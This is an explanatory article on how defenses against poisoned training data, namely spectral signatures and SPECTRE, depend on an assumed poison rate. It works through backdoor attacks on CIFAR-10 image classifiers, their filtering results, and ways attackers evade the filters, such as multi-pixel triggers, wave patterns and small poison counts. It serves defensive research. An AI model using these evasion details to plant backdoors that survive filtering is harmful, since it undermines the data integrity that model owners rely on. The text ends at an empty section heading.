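# Estimating the unknown poison rate when filtering poisoned training data

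## What the poison rate is and why a filter needs it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants or alters some training examples so that a model trained on the data does something the attacker wants. One common defense is filtering, in which the model's owner scores every training example by how much it differs from its neighbours, deletes the most unusual ones and retrains on the rest. Most filters of this kind require the owner to specify the poison rate, which is the share of the data that is poisoned, but the owner doesn't know it.

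Most of the work on this problem concerns backdoor attacks on image classifiers. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns from the poisons. The model gives the output the attacker chose when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) work with a very simple case on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They take pictures of trucks, set one pixel at a fixed position to a fixed colour, label the pictures "deer" and add them to the training set. With 250 such pictures, the trained network still classifies 92% of ordinary test images correctly, but it labels 89% of test images with the added pixel as "deer". The poisons are stored with the real deer images under the "deer" label, which is called the target class. A person looking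 through those images would notice the trucks, but later attacks use images that do look like the target class, so checking by eye doesn't work in general.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the filter on which much of the later work builds. The filter does not work on raw pixels, because images within a class differ from one another by far more than one pixel. The defender therefore first trains a network on the suspect data and records each image's activations at one of the later layers. This vector is the image's representation. Because the odd pixel reliably predicts the label "deer", training tends to amplify its effect, which shifts the representations of the poisoned trucks away from those of the real deer. Within each class, the defender then finds the direction along which the representations vary most and gives each image an outlier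 score equal to its squared distance from the class mean along that direction. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. In one run with 500 poisons and "bird" as the target class, seven poisons remained after filtering, and the attack success rate (the share of test images with the trigger that get the attacker's label) fell from 89.8% to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisons.

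How many images count as "the top" is a decision the scores do not make. The filter takes it from an assumed poison rate.

### One number, three denominators

The contamination fraction, usually written ε, is the share of a data set that is poison. Its value depends on which data set is meant. Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisons to the 5,000 clean images of one CIFAR-10 class. The poisons equal 10% of the clean images in that class, 9.1% of the 5,500 images the defender receives for it, and about 1% of the whole training set of 50,500.

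The table gives all three figures for attacks of several sizes, along with the success rates Hayase and colleagues measured for the one-pixel trigger before any defense. Each success rate comes from a single trained network.

| Poisons added | Share of the clean class | Share of the class as received | Share of the training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 0.99% | 94.2% |
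| 250 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.50% | 89.4% |
| 125 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.25% | 62.7% |
| 62 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.12% | 33.1% |
| 31 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 7.5% |

Papers use different denominators for the poison rate, ε. Hayase and colleagues divide the number of poisons by the number of clean examples in the target class, so a class with n clean images holds (1 + ε)n images in total. Tran and colleagues use ε in three ways. In their algorithm, it is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. In their theorem, it is the weight of the poisons in a mixture, and therefore their share of the whole class, poisons included. In their tables of results, it is the percentage of images added, so 250 poisons are 5%.

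The first two denominators give similar rates when the rate is low. A rate r measured against the clean class becomes r/(1 + r) of the class as received. The difference still matters to anyone trying to reproduce an experiment. To make poison 10% of the class as received, an attacker must add 556 images to the 5,000 clean images, not 500.

Confusing the poison rate of one class with that of the whole training set is a much worse mistake. If a defender is told that 1% of the training set is poisoned and gives that figure to a filter that works class by class, the filter will look for about 55 poisons in a class that contains 500. The whole-set rate also doesn't determine the class rate, because 500 poisons might all carry one label or be spread over ten labels with 50 in each.

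### How statisticians model the corruption

The filters borrow their mathematics from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when part of the sample is bad. Two models of the bad part are standard. The older is Peter Huber's, from 1964, in which every data point is an independent draw from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

P is the clean distribution, and Q can be any distribution. Huber's adversary chooses Q without seeing the sample and can only add points. The number of bad points among n draws is random, with an average of εn, and can exceed that average.

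*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a stronger adversary, which inspects n clean points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points, where ε is below one half. Removing clean points can do damage, as can adding bad ones, because the clean points that remain are no longer a fair sample. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) analyses a slightly different version, in which the number of replacements is random with an average of εn, and its proofs allow for up to twice that.

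The backdoor attacker falls between the two. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who has the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, which is much more than Huber's adversary knows. But the truck attack only adds images and leaves the real deer images unchanged. It is therefore safer to assume the stronger model, although it gives the attacker powers that the attack does not use.

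In both models, ε is a share of the data as received. If an adversary replaces 500 of 5,000 deer images with truck images, the class still has 5,000 images, and exactly 10% of them are poison. In the stronger model, ε is also an upper bound, so a class with 2% poison or none satisfies the definition for ε = 10%. A guarantee proved at 10% covers all of these cases but doesn't help tell them apart.

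### Where the rate enters a filter

A robust filter estimates the mean (or the covariance) of the clean data by repeatedly removing points that inflate the variance. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why this works. Suppose a fraction ε of bad points shifts the sample mean by a distance δ in some direction. The bad points must then lie on average δ/ε away from the true mean in that direction, which adds at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. If 10% of the sample is bad and the mean shifts by half a standard deviation, the bad points lie on average five standard deviations out and add at least 2.5 to a variance that should be 1. Excess variance of that size is easy to find, because the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix gives the direction of greatest variance. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would produce, the sample mean is already close to correct and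 the filter returns it. If the variance is too large, the filter projects every point onto that direction, deletes or down-weights those that lie too far out, and starts again. This removes some clean points too, but the analysis only has to ensure that the filter removes more bad points than good ones.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives a template in which this procedure needs a rate for its stopping rule, among other places. The filter stops at a threshold set to about what clean data would produce, and for data with thin, Gaussian-like tails that threshold rises with ε. If the assumed rate is too high, the filter may stop while poisons still distort the estimate, and if it is too low, the filter may keep removing clean data.

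The tail cutoff also depends on ε, the assumed poison rate. To set it, the algorithm compares the share of points beyond a distance T with the share that would be plausible for clean data, plus an allowance that grows with ε. A higher assumed rate means a larger allowance, so a point has to lie further out before the filter deletes it.

The rate also sets the number of deletions. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation of the earlier algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic settings. They fixed this by adjusting the cutoff with a binary search until the filter removes a fraction of the points between ε/2 and 3ε/2, which makes ε close to a quota. Backdoor filters drop the tail test entirely and delete a fixed multiple of the assumed number of poisoned points, often 1.5 times that number.

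Raising the assumed rate loosens a filter's stopping rule and tail cutoff but enlarges its quota, so whether the filter becomes stricter overall depends on the implementation. How the filter uses the rate also depends on the assumptions about the clean data. If the clean data is assumed only to have bounded variance, the same template uses a constant stopping threshold and a random cutoff, though the accompanying theorem still takes ε as an input.

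### How many, in which classes, and which ones

Three questions are easy to confuse: how many training examples are poisoned, which classes contain poisoned examples, and which examples are poisoned. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

A filter can be given the poisoned class and a large enough removal budget and still remove the wrong images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) tests its attack against the filter of Tran and colleagues. The test gave the filter the class that contained the poisons, an advantage a real defender would not have, and let it flag 135 of 800 images when only 100 were poisons. For most pairs of source and target class, the filter flagged none of the 100, and in its best case it found almost half. It failed because the representations of poisoned and clean images hardly differed.

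The theory is also weaker on the third question than a defender would like. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that a robust estimator does not have to find every outlier, only the "consequential" ones that act together to move the mean. Bad points scattered in random directions may be impossible to distinguish from good ones, but they roughly cancel out, so the estimate stays accurate. This is not enough for cleaning a training set, because a poisoned truck image that leaves the mean of the deer class unchanged can still teach the network to associate the pixel with deer.

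The question about classes matters because most classes may contain no poison. In the truck attack, nine of the ten classes are clean. A filter that deletes a fixed number of examples from each class will delete clean examples from those nine, and its output will look the same as if it had found poison there.

### Why the defender does not have the number

The attacker chooses the number of poisons, and an attacker who knows which filter is in use can choose a number that the filter handles badly. As the table shows, the one-pixel attack works to some degree with anywhere from about 60 to 500 poisons. Hayase and colleagues tested the filter of Tran and colleagues at several points in this range. With 500 poisons, the filter removed 471 and the backdoor was gone. With 125, it removed only clean images, and the attack success rate after retraining rose to 83%, compared with 63% without any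 defense.

The defender has little evidence for estimating the poison rate. A backdoor is designed not to lower accuracy on ordinary test images, so a normal evaluation does not reveal it. Many defenders also lack a set of known clean images from which to judge how much a class should vary.

The remaining option is to assume a rate. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, explain that if the assumed rate β is below the true rate, the guarantee no longer holds and the error can be arbitrarily large, while if β is above it, the guarantee holds but weakens as β grows. For the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance, the error bound is proportional to β√log(1/β), so a defender who assumes that 10% of the sample is poisoned when only 1% is gets an error bound about seven times larger than necessary.

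When a filter deletes data, excess caution does more tangible harm, and the harm is uneven. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans and ran their filter on the result. It removed most of the noise, but also some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. They attributed this to how few people from those places were in the data (Turkey had four). Rare but genuine examples also look like outliers, so a filter that is allowed to delete many examples will tend to delete them early.

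Experiments on backdoor filters mostly avoid this difficulty because the researchers plant the poisons themselves and set the deletion budget from the known count. In the comparison above, the filter that missed all 125 poisons had been given the correct count.

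## Spectral signatures: deleting 1.5 times an assumed number of poisons

The filter in that comparison is called spectral signatures. It uses the assumed number of poisons only when it deletes images, after it has scored them. The scores are therefore the same whether or not that number is right.

### The algorithm

Tran and colleagues' procedure starts with a suspect training set, an untrained network and ε, their upper bound on the number of poisons.

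1. Train the network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take one label, subtract the class mean R̄ from the representation R(xᵢ) of each of its n examples, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's top right singular vector, v, which is the direction of greatest variation.
4. Give example i the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Delete the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores.
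6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, then retrain the network from a new random initialization on what is left.

The defender doesn't need to know the target class, because the filter treats every class as if it were the target. The drawback is that every class loses the same number of examples.

The defender also has to choose which layer supplies the representations. Tran and colleagues used the second-to-last residual unit (a block of layers near the output) because, on average, the filter removed the most poisons there. A real defender could not choose a layer this way, because counting the removed poisons requires knowing which images are poisoned. The choice may not matter much, since the filter also worked on many of the other late layers.

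### Results when the number is right

The main experiments cover 18 backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 250 and with 500 poisons. Tran and colleagues report no run in which the filter received a wrong poison count. With 500 poisons, at most seven survived the filter. With 250, none survived in nine of the 18 runs, but 57 survived in the worst run. After retraining, the attack success rate in every run was still within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained without poisons. A second architecture, VGG, gave similar results with 500 poisons, of which at most 23 survived.

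The poisons that survived filtering were concentrated in the runs where the attack had worked least well. Among the runs with 250 poisons, twelve attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time before filtering, and the filter missed at most one poison in each. The other six succeeded less than 90% of the time, and the filter missed between one and 57 poisons in each. Tran and colleagues found similar results when they repeated their experiments with other random choices, but they report this only for runs in which the backdoor first reached a success rate of about 90%, so they provide less evidence about weaker attacks, where the filter did worst.

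Natural variety within a class might also hide poisons. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added cars with a trigger to that class. The filter removed every poison in all eight runs. One of the paper's conference reviewers still objected that it had no tests with harmless outliers, classes made up of clearly separate groups, or an attacker who tries to evade the filter.

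Hayase and colleagues later got less favourable results when they ran the filter on one-pixel attacks between ten pairs of classes. Each attack used 500 poisons, and they gave the filter the correct count. It deleted between 195 and 491 of the poisons, and in six of the ten cases the attack still succeeded more than 35% of the time after retraining. They do not explain why their results differ so much from the original results. The choice of classes may be part of the reason, because the results nearly agree on ships labelled "frog", which both groups tested. Nine of those poisons survived in the later test and at most three in the original.

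### The factor 1.5 and the guarantee

Tran and colleagues give no reason for the factor 1.5. A factor of 1 would be enough if every poison scored higher than every clean image, and the larger factor allows for mistakes in the ranking. With a bound of 500, the filter deletes 750 images, so it still removes every poison if up to 250 clean images score higher than the lowest-scoring poison. Hayase and colleagues used 1.5 because Tran and colleagues had, and tried other values only with their own scoring method.

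The theory doesn't supply the number either. In it, ε is the poisons' true share of the class. Tran and colleagues call the clean and poisoned representations "ε-spectrally separable" if, for some threshold t, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie further than t from the class mean along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisons lie closer than t. They write that removing the top ε of the class then "essentially" guarantees the removal of all the poisons.

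The definition guarantees less than that. Consider a class with 5,000 clean images and 500 poisons, so that ε is 9.1%. The definition allows up to 454 clean images to lie beyond t, and all of them could outrank every poison. Deleting the top 500 images would then catch only 46 poisons, and deleting the top 750 would catch 296. The defender would have to delete 954 images, almost 2ε, to be sure of catching every poison beyond t. This worst case is less likely when the gap between the two groups is wider, but it shows that 1.5 is a rule of thumb.

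The accompanying lemma gives a condition under which the groups are separable. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and let μ_D and μ_W be the clean and poisoned means. The lemma requires

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The means must be farther apart when the poisons are rarer. They must be at least 8.1σ apart with 500 poisons in the class, and at least 15.7σ apart with 125. The defender can't check this condition without knowing which images are poisons, and giving the algorithm a different bound doesn't change whether the condition holds.

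The lemma also describes whole distributions, whereas a defender has a finite sample. The finite-sample version requires a somewhat larger gap, a poison share below one quarter, and on the order of d log n/ε examples, where d is the length of a representation. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, d is 4,096. If the unstated constant in that formula were 1, a class with 9.1% poison would need about 600,000 images, more than 100 times as many as it has. The guarantee therefore explains why the filter can work but doesn't prove the result on CIFAR-10.

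### When the assumed number is wrong

The harm from a wrong bound is easiest to see when the ranking is perfect. In the table's hypothetical example, one CIFAR-10 class contains 500 poisons, each of the ten classes contains 5,000 clean images, and every poison scores higher than every clean image in its class.

| Assumed bound | Deleted per class | Deleted in total | Clean images deleted | Poisons left |
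|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 1,500 | 1,350 | 350 |
| 250 | 375 | 3,750 | 3,375 | 125 |
| 500 | 750 | 7,500 | 7,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 14,500 | 0 |

Even with the correct bound, the filter deletes 7,000 clean images, or 14% of the clean data. Of these, 6,750 come from the nine classes without poison and 250 from the target class. If the ranking is imperfect, the filter deletes more clean images and fewer poisons. The number of clean images lost grows with the number of classes, and small classes lose the largest share because the bound is a count, not a percentage. With a bound of 500, the filter deletes 15% of a clean class of 5,000 images but would delete all of a class of 750.

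Tran and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 after filtering and retraining. A network trained on the clean data classified 92.67% of ordinary test images correctly, and their 36 retrained networks scored between 92.24% and 93.03%, averaging 92.69%. If the experiments followed the published algorithm, filtering deleted about 15% of each class for half of those networks, leaving about 43,000 of 50,500 training images. Tran and colleagues did not break accuracy down by kind of image, so a loss among unusual images could have gone unnoticed. They also did not test a bound that was too high, such as the 1,000 in the table, which would delete 30% of every clean class.

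The factor 1.5 also protects against a small underestimate. The filter can still delete every poison if the ranking is perfect and the bound is at least two thirds of the true count. If the bound is lower, some poisons must remain. For example, a defender who assumes 250 poisons when there are 500 deletes at most 375 of them and leaves at least 125.

That can be enough for a working backdoor. In the tests by Hayase and colleagues, 125 one-pixel poisons gave an attack success rate of 62.7% for trucks labelled "deer", and between 76% and 96% for nine other pairs of classes. The comparison is approximate, because a filter leaves behind the poisons with the lowest scores, which may be less effective at creating a backdoor than an unfiltered set of 125.

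The algorithm has no step for identifying a class as clean. The filter uses only the direction v and ignores the top singular value, which measures how much the class varies along v and carries some information about whether the class is clean. In one example, this value rose from 1,194 for clean birds to 1,613 when Tran and colleagues added poisoned planes, and in another it rose from 1,017 for clean cats to 1,884 with poisoned cars. But clean classes already differ from one another, so a defender without clean data has no obvious normal value to compare against.

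### When the ranking is wrong

A larger budget makes up for an underestimate only if the poisons rank near the top. In the run with 125 one-pixel poisons, Hayase and colleagues gave the filter the correct count and applied it only to the target class, yet all 187 images it deleted were real deer. Their own defense, SPECTRE, caught at least 122 of the 125 with the same budget after rescaling the representations, so the budget was large enough. Deleting 187 images from the class at random would have removed four or five poisons, so the poisons must have looked more ordinary than the average deer along the direction the filter chose.

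Hayase and colleagues attribute such failures to the choice of v. Real deer images differ from one another in many ways, and the direction in which they differ most need not be the one that separates them from the trucks. If g is the distance between the two means, the poisons add

ε(1 − ε)g²

to the variance along the line that joins the means. The vector v points roughly along this line only if the total variance there exceeds the variance of the clean images in every other direction. With fewer poisons, ε is smaller, and natural variation can win.

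The published statistics for planes labelled "bird" allow a rough check. Tran and colleagues do not state the number of poisons, but 500 fits their figures. Squaring the top singular value and dividing by the number of images gives a maximum variance of about 285 for the clean birds. The poisons moved the class mean by 6.2, so the planes' mean is about 68 units from the birds' mean. That gap adds about 384 to the variance along the line between the means. Ordinary variation adds about 90, bringing the total well above 285, so v points toward the planes.

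Suppose the attacker uses fewer poisons while the gap and the ordinary variation stay the same. With 250 poisons, the total is about 300, only just above 285. With 125 it is about 200, so v points along a direction in which real birds differ from one another. The true gap probably changes with the number of poisons, so these figures are only a guide, but they fit the pattern Hayase and colleagues found for trucks labelled "deer", where the filter caught 471 of 500 poisons, 103 of 250 and none of 125. The lemma's condition is also stricter than necessary here. It would require a gap of at least 137 for the 500 planes, twice the actual gap, yet the filter left at most seven poisons in every run with 500 planes labelled "bird".

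The filter can fail abruptly as the number of poisons falls. Hayase and colleagues also tested an attack that slightly distorts real deer images to make them harder to classify and adds a small patch to each corner. In one version, the filter removed every poison when there were 250 but only one when there were 125, although the smaller attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

An attacker can also defeat the ranking by dividing the poisons into groups, giving each group a different pixel, and putting all the pixels on the test images. This spreads the signature over several directions, while the filter uses only one. With 500 poisons and two pixels, the filter caught 172, and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time after retraining. When the only trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image, the filter caught 19 of 500 poisons, and the success rate stayed at about 98%.

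### What happens when the filter deletes only clean images

If the filter deletes D clean images from a class of N images containing p poisons, the poisons' share of the class rises from p/N to p/(N − D). The network is then retrained on the same number of images that pair the trigger with the attacker's label, but on fewer clean images of the class.

Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise in success rate from 62.7% to 83.4% in the run with 125 one-pixel poisons to removing clean data. But the poison share rose only from 2.44% (125 in 5,125) to 2.53% (125 in 4,938). Doubling the poisons from 125 to 250, which takes the share to 4.8%, raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points. At that pace, a 0.09-point increase in the share would explain a rise of about one point, while the observed rise was almost 21.

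Some of the rest may be due to chance. In each setting, Hayase and colleagues trained one network before filtering and one afterwards, and two networks trained on the same data can learn a weak backdoor to different degrees. Their other runs in which the filter deleted no poisons show no consistent increase, as this selection illustrates.

| Attack | Poisons | Success before filtering | Success after retraining |
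|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, trucks labelled "deer" | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% |
| One pixel, trucks labelled "deer" | 62 | 33.1% | 51.9% |
| One pixel, cats labelled "ship" | 125 | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| One pixel, ships labelled "frog" | 125 | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| Wave pattern, trucks labelled "deer" | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Three pixels, trucks labelled "deer" | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% |

In 22 of their runs with pixel and wave triggers, the filter deleted no poisons and the attack had succeeded at least 10% of the time before filtering. The success rate rose in 14 of these runs and fell in eight. The finding that the filter left the backdoor in place is well supported, but the claim that it made the attack much stronger rests on a few individual runs.

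The dilution effect grows with the budget. Suppose a cautious defender facing the same 125 poisons sets the bound at 1,000, and the ranking is so poor that the top 1,500 images are all clean. Deleting them would raise the poisons' share of the class from 2.4% to 3.4% and remove 30% of the real deer.

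## SPECTRE: one assumed rate used in five places

Spectral signatures fail when real deer differ from one another more than they differ from the poisoned trucks. Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to correct for this. It estimates how much the clean images vary in each direction, then rescales the representations so that clean variation is equal in all directions (whitening). Poisons that add variance in one direction should then stand out. But the defender has to estimate the clean variation from data that contain the poisons, and SPECTRE's method for doing so needs the poison rate. A wrong rate therefore can change SPECTRE's scores and which class it filters, as well as the number of deletions, which is all it changes in spectral signatures.

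### The procedure

SPECTRE starts from the same representations as spectral signatures, and the defender supplies one assumed rate, β. The steps are as follows.

1. Take one class and project its representations onto the k directions of greatest variation.
2. Estimate the covariance of the clean images with a robust filter that uses β.
3. Whiten the data with that covariance and estimate the clean mean with a second filter that uses β.
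4. Give each image an outlier score that counts distance from the mean more heavily in directions with excess variance.
5. Mark the 1.5βn images with the highest scores, where n is the number of images in the class.
6. Try other values of k and the other classes, using the same β each time, and choose the combination whose marked images look most like poisons.
7. Delete the marked images from the chosen class and retrain.

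The rate therefore affects the covariance filter, the mean filter, the number of deletions, the choice of k and the choice of class. The meaning of n is also slightly ambiguous, because the published algorithm counts every image in the class while the experiments count only the clean ones. With 500 poisons and β = 10%, counting every image gives 825 deletions, and counting only the clean ones gives 750, the number in the experiments.

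The projection in step 1 is necessary because covariance is hard to estimate in many dimensions. The theorem behind the filters requires on the order of k²/ε² examples. For k = 20 and ε = 10%, that is about 40,000 even without the constant and logarithmic factors, but a CIFAR-10 class with 500 poisons has only 5,500. The evidence that SPECTRE works on such data therefore comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

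### The covariance filter

The filter splits the class in half, pairs the images, and subtracts one representation in each pair from the other, which cancels the unknown mean. A difference is contaminated if either image is a poison, so the contaminated share is almost 2ε. The published algorithm still passes ε to the filter. The theory absorbs factors of two into its constants, but they can matter in a finite sample.

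The filter next compares the differences with a Gaussian that has the same covariance. It finds the quadratic function whose variance in the data most exceeds its variance under the Gaussian, and stops if the ratio of the two variances is at most

1 + Cβ log²(1/β),

where C is a large constant that the algorithm leaves unspecified. If the ratio is higher, the filter deletes the differences that give the function extreme values, using a tail cutoff that also depends on β, and starts again. These deletions affect only the covariance estimate, so the images stay in the training set for now.

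Along a single direction, the ratio measures how heavy the tails are. Both poisons and unusual clean images make the tails heavier, and β determines how much of this the filter allows. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images with a Gaussian distribution and 125 poisons with the same distribution shifted by 3.3 standard deviations. The ratio is then 1.38. For a clean class with a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian, it is 1.30. The table shows what the filter does in each case if C = 1.

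| Assumed rate β | Highest ratio allowed | Clean class (1.30) | Class with 125 poisons (1.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.21 | Looks for points to delete | Looks for points to delete |
| 2.4% (correct) | 1.34 | Stops | Looks for points to delete |
| 10% | 1.53 | Stops | Stops |

If β is too high, the poisons remain in the covariance estimate. In this example, whitening then moves them only slightly closer, from 3.3 to 2.9 standard deviations. More seriously, the poisons' extra variance disappears, because whitening with the covariance of all the data gives every direction the same variance. The scores then give no extra weight to the direction that separates the poisons. The harm from raising β has a limit, because the allowed ratio peaks when β is about 13.5%.

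If β is too low, the theorem no longer applies, and the filter may delete clean differences. If it does, it underestimates the natural variation in the affected directions, which whitening then exaggerates. Unusual but genuine deer therefore get higher scores and may be deleted instead of poisons.

Hayase and colleagues replaced the robust covariance estimate with the ordinary covariance of the whole class and kept the number of deletions correct. This resembles the extreme case, in which the filter stops immediately. The table shows how many poisons some of these runs removed.

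| Attack | Poisons | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One wave pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

Filtering with the ordinary covariance left 74 of 125 one-pixel poisons in the data, while filtering with the robust covariance left one. A moderate overestimate of the rate should do less damage than this, since the filter would still remove some poisons before stopping. But the experiment shows that a correct deletion budget cannot make up for a poor covariance estimate.

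*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows the same failure in a theoretical example. Clean data vary widely in every direction except one, and all the poisons lie at a single point along that direction. Without whitening, the direction of greatest variation can be almost perpendicular to the poisons. After whitening with the ordinary covariance, all directions have equal variance, so picking the top direction amounts to choosing at random.

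### The mean filter

The second filter works on the whitened data and follows the template of Diakonikolas and colleagues. It stops when the variance in every direction differs from 1 by at most a constant times β log(1/β), where the constant is also unspecified.

An overestimate does limited harm here. Because a shift of δ in the mean adds at least δ²/ε to the variance, poisons that remain when the filter stops can move the mean by at most about

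√(εβ log(1/β)).

With 125 poisons in 5,125 images, this limit is 0.05 standard deviations when the defender assumes the correct rate and 0.08 when the defender assumes 10%. Such a small shift should barely change the ranking of images that lie several standard deviations from the center.

An underestimate can make the filter react to sampling error. Suppose a clean Gaussian class has 5,000 images and k is 50. The covariance estimated from the 2,500 differences is imperfect, so whitening with it typically leaves the variance in some direction about 0.2 away from 1. If the unspecified constant is 1, an assumed rate of 10% sets the limit at 0.23, and the filter accepts this deviation. An assumed rate of 2.4% sets the limit at 0.09, so the filter starts looking for outliers even though the class is clean.

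### The scores and the number of deletions

The score itself doesn't use β. It comes from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, who wanted to catch outliers that are unusual in several different directions. Hayase and colleagues use the version

τᵢ = hᵢᵀQhᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)),

where hᵢ is the whitened representation of image i, Σ is the covariance of the whitened data and ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue. At α = 0, the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by k, so all directions count equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the top direction alone. SPECTRE uses α = 4, which gives the top direction e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with no excess variance.

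This compromise helped in two of the three attacks in one test. With 500 one-pixel poisons, a score based only on the top direction missed 118, while the score with α = 4 missed none. With 250 two-pixel poisons, the top-direction score missed 97, plain distance missed 69 and the α = 4 score missed 30. With 62 three-pixel poisons, the α = 4 and top-direction scores each missed five, and plain distance missed 22.

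Dong and colleagues also describe a filter for estimating a mean. In outline, it repeatedly scores the points and deletes those with very high scores until the largest eigenvalue falls below a constant, so the number of points deleted depends partly on the data. SPECTRE instead uses the scores once and deletes a preset number of images, 1.5βn.

Hayase and colleagues tested sensitivity to this choice by varying the number of deletions from zero to twice the true number of poisons, in attacks with 500 one-pixel, 250 two-pixel and 125 three-pixel poisons. In all three, the share of poisons removed hardly changed once the number of deletions reached the number of poisons. The ranking was good enough that a factor of 1 would have worked almost as well as 1.5.

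This test changes only how far down a fixed ranking the filter deletes. A defender who supplies a wrong β also changes the two filters that produce the ranking, so the test doesn't show what happens when the poison rate is wrong. Hayase and colleagues report no run in which the estimator received a wrong rate. Their results are good evidence that SPECTRE is insensitive to the number of deletions for these three attacks, but not that it is insensitive to β.

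BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defenses, includes a later version of SPECTRE. The documentation for this version, *detection_pretrain.spectre*, lists a percentile cutoff and a number of clean samples as parameters, but no poison rate. The percentile still fixes in advance the share of images that score above the cutoff, so the defender still has to guess at the poison rate when choosing it.

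### Choosing k and the target class

No single value of k worked for every attack. If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction that separates the poisons, and if k is too large, the projection includes directions in which clean images have heavy tails. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poisons on average and none in its worst case. With k fixed at 100, it removed 86.8% on average and 4% in its worst case.

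SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k. For each one, it sets aside the 1.5βn marked images, computes the covariance of the rest, uses it to whiten the whole class, and calculates the average outlier score. If the marked images are poisons, the whole class varies much more than the remaining images do, and the average is high. Choosing the k with the highest average removed 98.2% of the poisons on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Choosing the best k knowing which images were poisons would have removed 98.6% and 90.3%.

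The target class identifier applies the same comparison to every class and chooses the one with the highest average. Hayase and colleagues ran it on all attacks with a success rate above 33%, and it identified the correct class every time. SPECTRE therefore deletes images from only one class, while spectral signatures also deletes images from the other nine.

A wrong β can distort the choice of both k and the target class. If β is too low, some poisons remain among the images used to estimate the covariance, which makes good and bad values of k look more alike and the target class harder to distinguish from the others. If β is too high, the filter sets aside many clean images from the tails. The remaining images vary less than the class as a whole, so the average score rises even in classes without poison, and it rises most in classes with heavy tails.

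A simplified calculation shows how a clean class could then get the highest score. It uses a single direction and three classes with 5,000 clean images each. One class is Gaussian, one is Laplace, which has heavier tails, and one is Gaussian with 125 added poisons, each five clean standard deviations from the mean. In each class, the filter sets aside the most distant images, and the average score is the variance of the whole class around its clean mean divided by the variance of the remaining images.

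| Assumed rate β | Clean, Gaussian | Clean, heavy-tailed | Gaussian with 125 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| 5% | 1.46 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
| 10% | 1.92 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| 20% | 3.23 | 5.77 | 4.82 |

When the assumed rate is close to the true one, the poisoned class scores highest. When it is 10%, the heavy-tailed clean class scores slightly higher, and SPECTRE would delete only clean images. Real representations have many directions, so we can't use these numbers to predict when the identifier would fail on CIFAR-10. Strong attacks leave a large margin for error, with average scores on the order of 100 for one attack with 500 poisons. The margin is smaller for weak attacks, with averages roughly between 1.2 and 1.6 for a two-pixel attack with 31 poisons.

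Even with a correct rate, the identifier always selects the class with the highest average. It has no threshold below which it would treat the data set as clean. On clean CIFAR-10 data, a defender who assumes 500 poisons would delete 750 genuine images from the selected class. If an attacker uses two target classes, SPECTRE cleans at most one of them. The defender could check for a second high average, but Hayase and colleagues don't say how high it should be.

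Relying on one class also means that choosing the wrong one can leave all the poisons in the training data. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) tests SPECTRE on four attacks, deleting 1.5 times the true number of poisons, all from the class with the highest score. In every case, SPECTRE removed none of the poisons and about 0.1% of the clean data. Spectral signatures removed between 43% and 97.5% of the poisons in the same four attacks, but also about 18% of the clean data. A wrong choice of class would explain why SPECTRE removed no poisons, although a poor ranking within the right class could also produce this result.

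### Small attacks and difficult classes

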